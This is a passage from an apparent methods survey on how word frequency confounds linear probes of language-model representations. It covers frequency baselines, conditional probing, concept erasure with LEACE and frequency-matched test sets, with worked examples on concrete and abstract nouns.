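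Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate the counts from the model itself. For facts such as "John Lennon was the lead singer of The Beatles", they measured the probability the model gave the right answer, how often it answered correctly, and how well a linear map reproduced or edited the answer. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict frequency from these measurements. They fitted the forest on one language model and tested it on another, adjusting for the total amount of training text. The table shows the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count.

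| Tested on | Count to predict | With linear-map scores | With log probabilities | Always the average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Object | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| OLMo-7B | Object | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-J | Co-occurrence | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| OLMo-7B | Co-occurrence | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Linear structure clearly helps predict object counts in GPT-J and helps somewhat less in OLMo-7B. The higher percentages for co-occurrence counts are misleading because these counts cluster around their average, so guessing the average already works well. Merullo and colleagues consider their co-occurrence predictions barely better than this baseline. The gap is one point in OLMo-7B and 19 points in GPT-J, but in GPT-J the predictions and the baseline both have spreads of more than ten points.

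Individual predictions can be far off. The predictor estimated 974,550 occurrences of "Boötes", which actually appeared 2,817 times. It estimated 5,826 occurrences of "Princess Diana" from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. Even predictions within a factor of ten of the true count can fall anywhere in a hundredfold range, and errors of that size would leave much of the frequency difference between classes in a supposedly matched set.

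A more basic problem with using this predictor as a control in a probing study is that it infers frequency from how well a linear map works on the model's vectors, which is close to what a linear probe measures. If a model represents a rare fact unusually well, the predictor would predict that the fact is frequent, and controlling for predicted frequency would remove some of the effect under study. The method may still be useful for its original purpose of learning about undisclosed training data.

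### Which popularity signal best tracks what models know

Ni and colleagues compared three proxies for how often an item appeared in training: the popularity of a question's subject, the popularity of its correct answer, and how often the two occur together. They measured popularity by sitelinks, the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. The questions asked for a film's director, a song's performer or a basketball player's birthplace. The researchers tested six models on the film and song questions but analysed only three of them on basketball, where the others were right less than 10% of the time.

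The three signals overlap, since famous films tend to have famous directors. Ni and colleagues therefore converted each signal and the models' accuracy to ranks, then correlated each signal with accuracy after removing from both what the other two signals could predict linearly. The correlations, averaged over models, are as follows.

| Questions | Co-occurrence | Subject popularity | Answer popularity |
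|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Songs | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Basketball | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Co-occurrence was the strongest signal in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Ni and colleagues conclude that it tracks accuracy best, but its lead is clear only for songs. For films it is level with subject popularity, and for basketball, answer popularity did better in two of the three models. Wikipedia rarely mentions a player together with his birthplace. The median was three documents for questions that ChatGPT answered correctly and one for those it got wrong. Ni and colleagues suggest that such sparse data are hard for weaker models to learn from. The models may also have been guessing well-known cities. Those guesses would be right more often for players born there, so accuracy would correlate with answer popularity even if the models did not know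 the birthplaces.

The ranking also depends on how well each stand-in measures the frequency it stands for. A noisy measure correlates less with everything, and the number of language editions is a coarse measure of how often a name appears in English text. The study also measured the models' answers rather than probing their vectors.

Ni and colleagues divided each question's co-occurrence count by the popularity of its subject to estimate whether the fact is one of the main things written about that subject. Among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, models were more accurate when this ratio was higher. For example, models can more easily recall the director of an obscure film, if most texts about the film mention the director, than a minor fact about a famous film. A study of factual knowledge should therefore record the subject's own count as well as the co-occurrence count.

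### Matching the count to the claim

The right count depends on which of the three mechanisms from the previous section the researcher wants to rule out. Ruling out the shortcut requires the count that could predict the label, and ruling out the quality effect requires the count that reflects how much the model could have learned about the property. Ruling out memorisation requires only the number of times the word occurs in the probe's own training data, so no corpus search is needed.

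For a property of words, such as concreteness, the word's pretraining frequency is usually both the count a probe could use as a shortcut and the count that most affects how well the model knows the property. For facts, these two counts can differ. Suppose a probe predicts whether a country is in Africa. If the training text mentions African countries less often than others, the probe could use each country's total mentions as a shortcut. But how well the model knows the answer probably depends more on how often the country appears near "Africa". The researcher then needs both counts, because countries matched on total mentions may still differ in how often the text says where they are.

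A probe that separates true statements from false ones is more likely to use co-occurrence counts as a shortcut than word counts. "Paris" may occur equally often in the true and the false statements, but in the training data it appears near "France" much more often than near "Chile". Pair counts would therefore separate most of the statements, even though word counts would not differ between the two classes.

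## Testing what frequency alone can predict

Once each item in the probe set has a count, a researcher can test how well the counts alone predict the labels. This test takes little effort and should come first, because a probe can use frequency as a shortcut only if frequency predicts the labels. If it does, the researcher then has to work out how much the vectors improve prediction beyond the counts.

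### The frequency-only baseline

A frequency-only baseline is a classifier that sees one number per item, the logarithm of its count, and predicts the same labels as the probe. For two classes it is usually a logistic regression:

log-odds of "concrete" = a + b · log(1 + c)

Here c is the item's count, a and b are learned in training, and the log-odds are the log of the ratio of the probability of "concrete" to the probability of "abstract". The baseline should use the same training items, test items and accuracy measure as the probe. If the researcher averages the probe's accuracy over five splits of the data, the baseline's accuracy should be averaged over the same five splits.

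A regression on log count alone can place only one cut-off, with one class above it and the other below. If one class sits mostly at middle frequencies and the other at both extremes, this baseline will score close to chance, even though the counts predict the labels well. To avoid this, the researcher can divide the log count into about ten bands and give the classifier one yes-or-no input per band.

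In the constructed noun example, the probe beats guessing by 36 points, and frequency alone can account for 30 of them. The probe's 6-point lead over the frequency baseline suggests that it uses something besides frequency, but doesn't show that most of its score comes from that. A tie would also be ambiguous, because two classifiers can both score 80% while getting different nouns right.

### Length, token counts and other surface features

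Rare words tend to be longer than common ones, and tokenizers split them into more pieces. A probe may pick up these features too, so a fuller baseline adds the number of characters and tokens to the log count. The same idea works for probes on a model's output table. For example, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) included a control that used only each token's frequency, length and a few similar features.

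Studies that probe whole prompts often compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which trains probes to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones, ran four text-only classifiers on the same eight splits as the probes. One used only the number of characters in the prompt. The best used sequences of three to five characters, and it became the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a text classifier, and it reports the gap between the probe's peak score and the strongest baseline.

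Taking the probe's best layer gives it a dozen or more attempts, so the researcher should choose the layer on separate data. A text baseline also cannot replace a frequency baseline. Text classifiers of this kind weight a word by how few prompts in the probe set contain it, which carries no information about the pretraining text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses a text classifier that also drops any word that occurs in only one question. If each question asks about a different person, the classifier drops most of the names, while the model's vectors may still show which names are rare, so a probe could beat the classifier by using frequency.

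### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead when the two use different information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical representation that encodes part of speech only for words whose identity doesn't settle it, such as "run". Few words are ambiguous in this way, so a probe of this representation would score below a baseline that predicts each word's usual part of speech. The difference would be negative, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

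Their remedy is to give the baseline to the probe. Let h be the hidden vector and B the baseline, which could be the log count and the word's length. The researcher trains one probe on B and h together and another on B with zeros in place of h:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is a measure of performance. The first probe already has everything in B, so h earns credit only for what it adds.

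Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits. A probe assigns a probability p to the correct label of each test item, and its loss is the average of −log₂ p. For a chosen kind of probe, such as linear ones, H(Y | B) is the lowest average loss that any probe of that kind can reach when it predicts the label Y from B. The information that h adds is then

I(h → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h)

This is usable information, meaning information that the chosen kind of probe can extract. A more flexible probe may find more.

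Hewitt and colleagues used a model's input vectors as the baseline, to measure what its later layers add. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent loss between the layers. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, conditional probing showed that the later layers lost only the part-of-speech information already available in the input vectors.

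The choice of baseline depends on the claim being tested. A word's input vector encodes its frequency but may also encode its concreteness. In a study of concreteness, conditioning on the input vector could therefore remove some of the relevant evidence. Conditioning on the log count would avoid this problem.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed a related measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They proved that with an ideal probe, subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it give the same result, as long as the baseline can be computed from the vectors. Frequency meets this condition if the vector identifies the word, because the word determines the count. The two methods give different results in practice because real probes are limited. When Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with word vectors that ignore context, BERT's gave a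 higher estimate of the information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages.

In conditional probing, log count is one input alongside perhaps 4,096 from the vector. The usual penalty on large weights can stop the probe from using log count fully, so the researcher should put it on a comparable scale or exempt it from the penalty. The 4,096 extra inputs can also make the larger probe overfit, and the measured gain may then be negative even though the vectors contain useful information.

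### The noun example in bits

Half of the 1,000 nouns are concrete and half are abstract, so with no other information, the uncertainty about a noun's label is 1 bit. Concrete nouns make up 80% of the frequent nouns and 20% of the rare ones. Knowing whether a noun is frequent or rare reduces the uncertainty to 0.722 bits, so frequency alone provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the label.

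The probe's yes-or-no output is correct for 86% of the examples in each class. This leaves 0.584 bits of uncertainty about the class, so the output supplies 0.416 bits of information.

To find what the output adds beyond frequency, take the two together. On 860 nouns the probe's answer matches the frequency rule, and the shared answer is right for 760 of them, or 88%. The uncertainty left for these nouns is 0.519 bits each. On the other 140 the two disagree and the probe is right for 100, or 71%, which leaves 0.863 bits. The average is

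0.86 × 0.519 + 0.14 × 0.863 = 0.567 bits

Frequency alone left 0.722 bits of uncertainty, and adding the output reduces this by another 0.155 bits. Subtracting the frequency score from the output score would have given 0.416 − 0.278 = 0.138 bits, slightly less, because the output does not contain all the information that frequency provides. About 0.26 of the output's 0.416 bits, or 63%, duplicate information in the frequency count.

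The same calculation works for the two pure mechanisms, the shortcut and the quality effect.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Bits from its output | Bits beyond frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 80% | 0.278 | 0 |
| The probe in the example | 86% | 0.416 | 0.155 |
| Quality effect only | 87.5% | 0.524 | 0.246 |

A pure shortcut adds nothing, as expected. The quality effect adds the most, but all of its gain comes from the frequent nouns, which contribute 0.49 bits each. A positive gain, like an improvement over the frequency rule, is only an average over the vocabulary.

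These figures use only the probe's yes-or-no answers. In a real study, the researcher would use the probe's probabilities, which also reflect its confidence, and would usually find somewhat more information.

### Likelihood-ratio tests and partial correlation

Many researchers reach for ordinary regression instead. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the log count, then fit another that also includes the probe's score. The likelihood L of each model is the probability it assigns to the actual labels, and the test statistic is

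2 (ln L₁ − ln L₀)

where L₁ belongs to the model with the probe's score. If the score adds nothing, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used such a test to show that a probe for how familiar a name is to a model predicts wrong answers beyond what Wikipedia page views do.

The statistic is roughly 1.39 times the number of items times the gain in bits. For the 1,000 nouns it is about 215, far above the threshold, but a gain of only 0.003 bits would also exceed it. With a thousand items or more, a significant result is a poor guide to how much the vectors add, so a study should report the gain alongside it.

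The probe's scores must come from items outside its training data, because a probe that has memorised its training labels would score perfectly on the training items.

Partial correlation, which Ni and colleagues used to compare measures of popularity, suits scores that run along a scale. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) writes out the procedure as two regressions on the controls and a correlation between their errors, although there the controls are the layer and the dataset instead of frequency. With one control F, the result also follows directly from the three ordinary correlations between the label Y, the probe's output S and F:

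r(Y, S | F) = (r_YS − r_YF · r_SF) / √((1 − r_YF²)(1 − r_SF²))

In the noun example, the output correlates at 0.72 with both the label and frequency, and frequency correlates at 0.6 with the label. Controlling for frequency lowers the correlation between output and label to 0.52.

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) applies this method to *concreteness*. It compares the distances between words in several models with differences in the words' concreteness ratings, controlling for frequency, length and spelling similarity. The partial correlation was 0.30 for fastText and 0.29 for word2vec, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. It was 0.17 and 0.22 for two sizes of BERT and 0.06 for GPT-2. Concreteness therefore shapes most of these spaces beyond its link with frequency, but even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation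 in distances.

Frequency can also account for the whole effect. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) tests whether surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is to a language model, predicts the age at which Spanish-speaking children learn nouns. Log frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation in age. Among 154 nouns with enough recorded speech to children, surprisal from three models correlated with age at 0.14 to 0.17, but none of the three significantly improved prediction beyond frequency and length. One came close (p = 0.055), but its coefficient had the opposite sign from its simple correlation with age, so it would be weak support for surprisal as a predictor.

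Controlling for one frequency count while testing another can help choose between them. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often an entity appears under any of its names with how often one particular name appears. For questions that used the entity's standard name, the total count still correlated with accuracy after controlling for the name's own count. After controlling for the total count, the correlation between the name's own count and accuracy was usually near zero or negative. This result supports summing counts over aliases.

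### Errors in the counts

These adjustments assume that the counts measure frequency accurately, but the vectors may encode frequency more accurately than counts from a borrowed corpus do. Suppose the researcher's counts put one noun in ten on the wrong side of the line between frequent and rare, equally often in every group. The frequency rule then scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, while a probe that uses only true frequency scores 80%.

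This probe has no access to concreteness, but it beats the baseline by 6 points, the same margin as the probe in the original example. Under conditional probing, it gains 0.105 bits over the measured frequency alone. Its likelihood-ratio statistic is about 145, its partial correlation with the label is 0.41, and more data would make the false result look more certain.

One way to check a frequency baseline is to add a second count from another corpus. If the probe's gain over the baseline then shrinks noticeably, the first count missed some frequency information, and the second probably does too.

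### Erasing frequency from the vectors

Another approach is to edit the vectors so that a linear probe can no longer predict frequency from them, then retrain the probe for the target property. The usual tool is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), from Belrose and colleagues (2023). They proved that no linear classifier can predict a set of classes better than a constant guess if and only if every entry of the vectors has zero covariance with the class labels. LEACE makes the smallest change to the vectors, on average, that achieves this. It also works for a number such as log count, so that no linear regression on the edited vectors can predict log count better than its mean does.

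For log count, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − s · (F̂(h) − F̄) / Var(F̂)

Here F̂(h) is the log count that an ordinary linear regression predicts from h, F̄ is the average log count, and s lists the covariance of each entry of h with log count. LEACE predicts the log count from the vector and subtracts the part of the vector that usually goes along with that prediction. Random errors in the counts harm LEACE less than they harm a baseline, because they make s smaller without changing its direction. With enough data, LEACE still removes the right direction.

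Projecting out the regression's weight vector, the frequency direction, generally leaves some frequency information behind, since other entries of h may be correlated with those the regression relied on. An older method, iterative null-space projection, therefore works in rounds, each of which trains a probe for the unwanted property and projects out its weights. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds to remove part of speech from BERT's vectors. This deleted 360 dimensions and still left a probe scoring above the majority baseline, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions.

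Erasing log count with LEACE can damage the property a researcher wants to probe. A linear probe trained afterward can only use scores that are uncorrelated with log count over the whole data set. It therefore can't predict concreteness perfectly, because concreteness correlates with log count in the data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and derived a formula for the damage.

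Their formula can be applied to the nouns. Suppose that one direction in the vectors encodes concreteness and is unrelated to frequency among nouns of the same class, while another encodes frequency. Within the frequent nouns, and within the rare ones, let the concreteness score rank a random concrete noun above a random abstract one 95% of the time. This percentage is called the AUROC, and 50% is guessing. Before erasure the AUROC is 0.95 for the whole set as well. Erasure forces frequent and rare nouns to have the same average score, although 80% of the frequent ones and only 20% of the rare ones are concrete. It can only do so by lowering the scores of frequent nouns relative to rare ones. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the chance of ranking a frequent concrete noun above a rare abstract one becomes

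Φ((1 − β) · Δ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the distance between the classes in standard deviations (2.33 here) and β is the difference between the two shares, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This gives 0.74. Such pairs make up 64% of all comparisons, and the overall AUROC falls to 0.82. The drop looks like evidence that the probe had been relying on frequency, which it had not.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found worse damage from iterative null-space projection. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted property at all, so a good removal method should not have affected them. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the researchers removed information about whether negation words were present. The classifier ended up guessing at every nonzero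 level of correlation between the two properties. A probe for the unwanted property also learns to use features of the correlated target, so each round of projection removes some of both. Kumar and colleagues did not test LEACE, which stops after one step and cannot destroy everything in this way, but the damage in the noun example has the same cause.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a fix that erases the concept while keeping the vectors' covariance with the target label. Its benefit is limited when a new probe is then trained. He, Li and colleagues point out that, for a two-valued concept, a linear probe trained from scratch without a weight penalty gives the same predictions after either method.

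Their own variant removes the covariance between vectors and the unwanted attribute separately within each class of the target. In the noun example, it would delete the frequency direction and leave the concreteness score intact. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. It looks better suited to frequency confounds than plain LEACE, but that extrapolates from tests on yes-or-no attributes of images.

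Erasing log count from the vectors as a single number removes only its linear relation with them. A vector entry that is high for very common and very rare words, and low in between, may have no covariance with log count. Dividing the counts into ten bands and erasing the bands as classes removes up to nine directions and gives every band the same average vector. Even then, a non-linear probe could use vector length if it differs between bands.

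Frequency can also remain linearly readable within each class. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. A new probe trained after frequency is erased may likewise recover some use of it.

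Researchers should therefore try to predict frequency from the erased vectors with both linear and non-linear probes, and measure the error on individual words rather than accuracy on whole sentences. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), a probe run after LEACE labelled every word correctly in 0% of test sentences in nearly all conditions. But a probe can score 0% on that measure and still label single words well above chance.

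If LEACE is fitted on the test items, a linear probe for the erased property scores at chance on them by construction, so the result is no evidence that the erasure works on other data. He, Li and colleagues fitted the eraser on one group of people, trained probes to recover the attribute on a second, and tested on a third. They also show that the error left on new data grows with the ratio of vector entries to fitting items. With 4,096 entries and 800 training nouns, the regression behind LEACE can reproduce every training count exactly, and much of what it removes would be noise.

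A frequency eraser needs only counts, not concreteness labels, so a researcher can fit it on tens of thousands of other words. Those words should resemble the probe set. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to remove the identity of twelve languages from sentence vectors. A classifier then recognised those twelve much less accurately, but it still identified six other languages, including German and Turkish, almost perfectly. An eraser fitted on common nouns may similarly fail on rare names.

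## Building frequency-matched test sets

A researcher can also control for frequency before training the probe, by choosing items so that frequency does not predict the label. In the noun example, the researcher keeps all 100 rare concrete nouns and all 100 frequent abstract nouns, and draws 100 at random from each of the other two groups, the 400 frequent concrete nouns and the 400 rare abstract nouns. Half of the nouns at each frequency level are then concrete, so the frequency rule gets 200 of the 400 nouns right, or 50%. The probe gets 95 right in each group that follows the rule and 50 right in each group that breaks it. Its accuracy is 290 out of 400, or 72.5%, compared with 86% on the original set.

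A score this far above 50% shows that the probe uses something besides frequency, but not that the vectors of rare nouns encode concreteness. A probe that shows only the quality effect would also score 72.5%, because it would get 95 frequent concrete, 95 frequent abstract, 100 rare abstract and no rare concrete nouns right. The researcher can tell the two probes apart by scoring frequent and rare nouns separately. The probe that shows only the quality effect would score 95% on frequent nouns and 50% on rare ones, while the probe in the example scores 72.5% on both.

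### Matching by bins

Real counts run along a scale, so the researcher has to divide them up first. The usual procedure is:

1. Sort the items into bins by log count, for example two bins for every factor of ten.
2. In each bin, find the class with the fewest items, draw that many items at random from every class, and drop the rest.
3. Check the result by training a frequency-only baseline on the matched items, with narrower bands than the bins. It should score at chance.
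4. Split each bin into training and test items, keeping all forms of a word on the same side, and then train and test the probe.

The check matters because the two classes can still differ greatly in frequency within a wide bin. Suppose 80 of the 100 frequent abstract nouns occur more than 100,000 times, but only 100 of the 400 frequent concrete nouns do. A random draw of 100 concrete nouns will contain about 25 above that line. A rule that labels frequent nouns above 100,000 abstract and the rest concrete is then right about 77.5% of the time, even though the bin contains equal numbers of each class. If the researcher splits the bin at 100,000 and matches again, the draw takes 80 concrete nouns from above the line and 20 from below it. The rule's accuracy falls to 50%, and the matched set stays the same size.

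*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, a brain-imaging study, had the same problem with participants' sex and recruitment site. It tested whether sex and site still predicted alcohol misuse after each of three corrections, and whether the brain data still predicted sex and site. The equivalent tests in a probing study are whether frequency predicts the label and whether the vectors predict frequency. Matching should reduce the first prediction to chance, but not the second, because it doesn't change the vectors.

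Researchers should filter words before matching them, because a filter applied afterwards can undo the matching. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), a study of how language models respond to repeated words, started with 261 hand-picked English nouns balanced over the same four groups as the noun example. It divided frequent from rare words at 5.0 on the Zipf scale (the base-10 logarithm of occurrences per billion words), or one occurrence per 10,000 words. It then kept only words that a model's tokenizer does not split, which left 182 to 258 words depending on the model, and about 168 shared by all the models. Rare words are more likely to split, so such a filter probably removes more of them.

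Some frequency bins will contain only one class. Hardly any noun is as common as "the" or "of", so a test set that matches nouns with articles and prepositions has to leave out the most frequent words. The result then applies only to the range of frequencies where the classes overlap, and a study should report that range and the number of items it kept in each bin.

### Matching by pairs

The alternative to binning is to pair each concrete noun with an abstract noun of nearly the same count. Epidemiologists do this when they match each patient with a similar person who doesn't have the disease. *A review of spatial causal inference methods for environmental and epidemiological applications* (2020) notes that researchers most often analyse such data with conditional logistic regression, which models which member of a pair is the patient. For a probe with weights w, the chance that the first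 noun of a pair is the concrete one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h₁ − h₂)))

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors of the two nouns. The constant b has dropped out because it adds the same amount to both scores. A probe that favours one class overall therefore gains nothing, and neither does a probe that reads only frequency, since the two nouns have the same count. The natural score is the share of pairs in which the probe ranks the concrete noun higher, with 50% as chance.

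Pairs match frequency more closely than bins, and a strict limit on how far apart the two counts may be avoids the differences that remain within a bin. But a strict limit leaves more nouns without a partner, and the pairs depend on the order in which the researcher forms them. Pairing is also harder with more than two classes. Binning works better for a property like part of speech, and pairing for a yes-or-no property with few items.

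### Matching the test set, the training set or both

The 72.5% comes from a probe trained on ordinary nouns, where frequency predicts the label, and tested on matched ones. It shows how much this probe depends on frequency, not how well the vectors encode concreteness. A probe trained on matched nouns couldn't rely on frequency and might learn to detect concreteness better.

The idealised vectors from the discussion of erasure, which have one direction for concreteness and another for frequency, show the size of the difference. With unlimited training data, the best linear probe gets these scores.

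| Probe trained on | Tested on ordinary nouns | Tested on matched nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nouns | 91% | 84% |
| Matched nouns | 88% | 88% |

The probe trained on ordinary nouns learns that a frequent noun is four times as likely to be concrete as abstract, so it leans towards "concrete" for frequent nouns and "abstract" for rare ones. This bias raises its accuracy on ordinary nouns and lowers it on frequency-matched ones. Testing on ordinary nouns overstates what the vectors encode about concreteness, and matching only the test set understates it. Matching both the training and test sets gives the correct figure of 88%, which is the accuracy the concreteness direction supports on its own.

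Matching only the training set also gives the right figure in this idealised case, and it keeps the test set large. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used this design in *Fresh in memory*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on facts about one group of invented names and then on facts about another, and trained probes to tell from the model's vectors which group a name belonged to. Because the probes might have been relying on simple statistics of the vectors, such as length, the researchers balanced six statistics at once. They divided each statistic into bins and drew equal numbers of names from both groups in every combination of bins.

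With 15 bins for each of six statistics, there are 15⁶ combinations, or more than 11 million, for 12,800 training names. The method therefore drops many names, and a probe trained on the rest could do worse because it has less data. To check this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained probes on random subsets of the same size. At eight of the ten token positions they tested, the balanced probes did about as well as those trained on random subsets, so the statistics explain little of the result at those positions. This experiment did not control for frequency, but a study that matches on frequency needs the same comparison to tell whether a lower score comes from removing the confound or from having less data.

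### When the counts are wrong

Frequency matching depends on accurate word counts, and a proxy for the true counts will put some words in the wrong band. Suppose the proxy misclassifies 20% of the nouns in each of the four groups. It then classes 80 of the 400 frequent concrete nouns as rare, along with 80 of the 100 rare concrete nouns. Half of the 160 concrete nouns it classes as rare are therefore actually frequent. Likewise, half of the abstract nouns it classes as frequent are actually rare.

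The researcher now draws 160 nouns from each of the four groups as measured. The stand-in count predicts the labels with 50% accuracy, so the set passes the check. But 72% of its concrete nouns are truly frequent and 72% of its abstract nouns are truly rare, so a probe that uses only true frequency scores 72%. The probe in the example scores 82%, compared with 72.5% on the properly matched set.

| Nouns in the wrong band | Nouns in the matched set | Score from the measured count | Score from true frequency |
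|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 460 | 50% | 58% |
| 10% | 520 | 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 640 | 50% | 72% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50% | 80% |

With a 5% error rate in the counts, frequency still predicts a word's class 8 points above chance. Errors have such a large effect because matching selects for them. Words whose counts look untypical for their class are scarce, so matching keeps nearly all of them, including many that look untypical only because their counts are wrong. Less accurate counts also produce larger matched sets, so an unexpectedly large set is not necessarily a good sign. In the last row, the counts are pure noise, so matching on them discards no words and does not control for frequency.

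As with the frequency baseline, a second count from another corpus can be used as a check. If it also misplaces 20% of the nouns, but independently of the first, it will predict the labels of the matched set 63% of the time, which shows that some frequency signal remains. The second count can also be used as a filter. If the researcher matches only nouns that both counts place in the same band, the set shrinks to 320 and true frequency predicts the labels 59% of the time. The gain would be smaller with real corpora because they share a lot of text.

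### Matched controls for 35 word categories

In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues kept the real set whole and built matched fake sets to compare it with. They studied when a model's output table comes to reflect the meanings of words, probing Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, at 32 points in training. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning into broad classes such as nouns for animals. They assigned a word to a class only if at least 60% of its WordNet entries fell there, and kept the 35 of 45 classes that had at least 20 whole-word tokens. They dropped verbs about the weather, for example, because that class had only one.

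For each class, they trained a linear probe to separate its tokens from every other token in the vocabulary, using two-thirds of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. The score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the probe's accuracy on tokens in the class and its accuracy on all other tokens, so a probe that always answers "not an animal" scores 0.5. The median score over the 35 classes rose from 0.499 before the language model was trained to 0.874 at the end of its training. A class counted as decodable once it scored at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its own starting value, at three checkpoints in a row. All 35 classes became decodable by step 1,000, about 0.7% of the way through training, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000.

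A probe might get these scores without using meaning, just by detecting ordinary English words of medium frequency, because the rest of the vocabulary includes word fragments, punctuation and numbers. He and colleagues ran three controls for this.

- A probe on metadata alone saw the token's log count, its length in characters, the length of its vector, whether it starts with a space, whether it is a special marker, and its rough type, such as lowercase word or digit. It predicted some classes well early in training. From step 512 on, the median accuracy of the real probes was higher.
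- Random token sets replaced each class with tokens from the same bins of metadata.
- Shuffled labels kept the tokens but swapped labels among those in the same bin.

The last two controls each give 20 scores per class at every checkpoint, and a class passes if its real score is above the 95th percentile for both controls. By step 512, 33 of the 35 classes passed, and by step 1,000 all of them did. About two would pass a 95% threshold by chance. The median real accuracy was 0.170 above the median threshold at step 512 and 0.272 above it at the end of training.

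Memorisation could help the real probes more than the random controls. A real class often contains several forms of one word, such as "dog" and "Dog", while a random set rarely does, and 37% of the positive test tokens had another form of the same word in the training data. When He and colleagues kept all forms of a word on one side of the split, the final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and 34 classes still became decodable by step 1,000. The exception was nouns for relations, with 24 tokens from only 14 words, which stayed at 0.500 throughout because all of its earlier success had come from repeated words. The researchers did not rerun the controls with the new split, but 34 classes still passed from step 1,000 on when compared with the old controls.

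The least satisfying part of the design is the frequency count, which comes from a separate sample of evaluation text, although Pythia's training corpus is public. Rare tokens will have counts near zero in that sample, so tokens of quite different frequency can share a bin. The procedure also relaxes the match when a bin is empty. Both problems make the random sets less closely matched than they appear, so the comparison probably understates how much frequency alone can do. Matching on vector length may partly compensate, since length varies with frequency in many models, and a margin of 0.272 leaves a good deal of room for error. The scores for single classes are less reliable because the smallest classes have about seven test tokens of their own, so one token moves the balanced accuracy by about seven points.

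The researchers repeated the probes on the larger Pythia-1B, where most classes again made their largest gains early, between steps 128 and 2,000. They did not run the metadata, random-set or shuffled-label controls on this model, so its results confirm the timing but do not test the role of frequency.

### Matching word pairs inside a sentence

When a probe tests for a property of a whole sentence, the frequency that matters may be that of a combination of words. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski et al., 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for models that turn a sentence into one vector. One of them, "semantic odd man out", is to detect whether a word in the sentence has been replaced. The researchers replaced a random noun or verb with another one. For instance, they changed "ploy" to "spoonful" in a sentence where someone wonders whether a thing was real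 or a ploy.

Careless word replacement would create word pairs that almost never occur, and a probe could detect a changed sentence from the rare pair alone, without information about whether the sentence makes sense. Conneau and colleagues therefore chose replacements that formed pairs with their left and right neighbours about as frequent, on a log scale, as the original pairs. No sentence appeared in both its original and its changed form, and no replacement word occurred in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The training set had 100,000 sentences, half of them changed.

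A classifier that used only the words in the sentence scored 38.0% on this task, and one that also used word pairs scored 39.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Conneau and colleagues take this as confirmation that surface cues don't reveal the changed word. But scores well below chance also suggest a cue that predicts the wrong label in the test set, so they support the frequency control less directly than they seem to. The rule about replacement words is a likely source of this cue. If "spoonful" is a replacement in the training data, a classifier learns to associate it with changed sentences, but in the test data the word can only occur in its natural place.

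Matching the pairs also didn't ensure that success reflects what a model learned from its training. The best type of sentence model scored about 73% after training on translation, but the same architecture with random weights scored 73.3%. Its input was pretrained word vectors, and averaging those vectors alone gave only 54.2%. The random network somehow combines the vectors in a way that exposes the odd word, and Conneau and colleagues could not explain how. The untrained model labelled 83% of the sentences as changed, whereas people accepted 62% of them. Frequency may still play a part, since the control matches the frequency of neighbouring word pairs but not of single words or longer phrases.

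The same benchmark controls for sentence length the way other studies control for frequency. One task is to predict how deeply a sentence's grammatical structure is nested. Longer sentences usually have deeper nesting, so the researchers sampled sentences in which length and depth were no longer correlated. A classifier given only length then scored 18.1% over eight classes, compared with 17.9% for always choosing the most common class.

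### What matching costs

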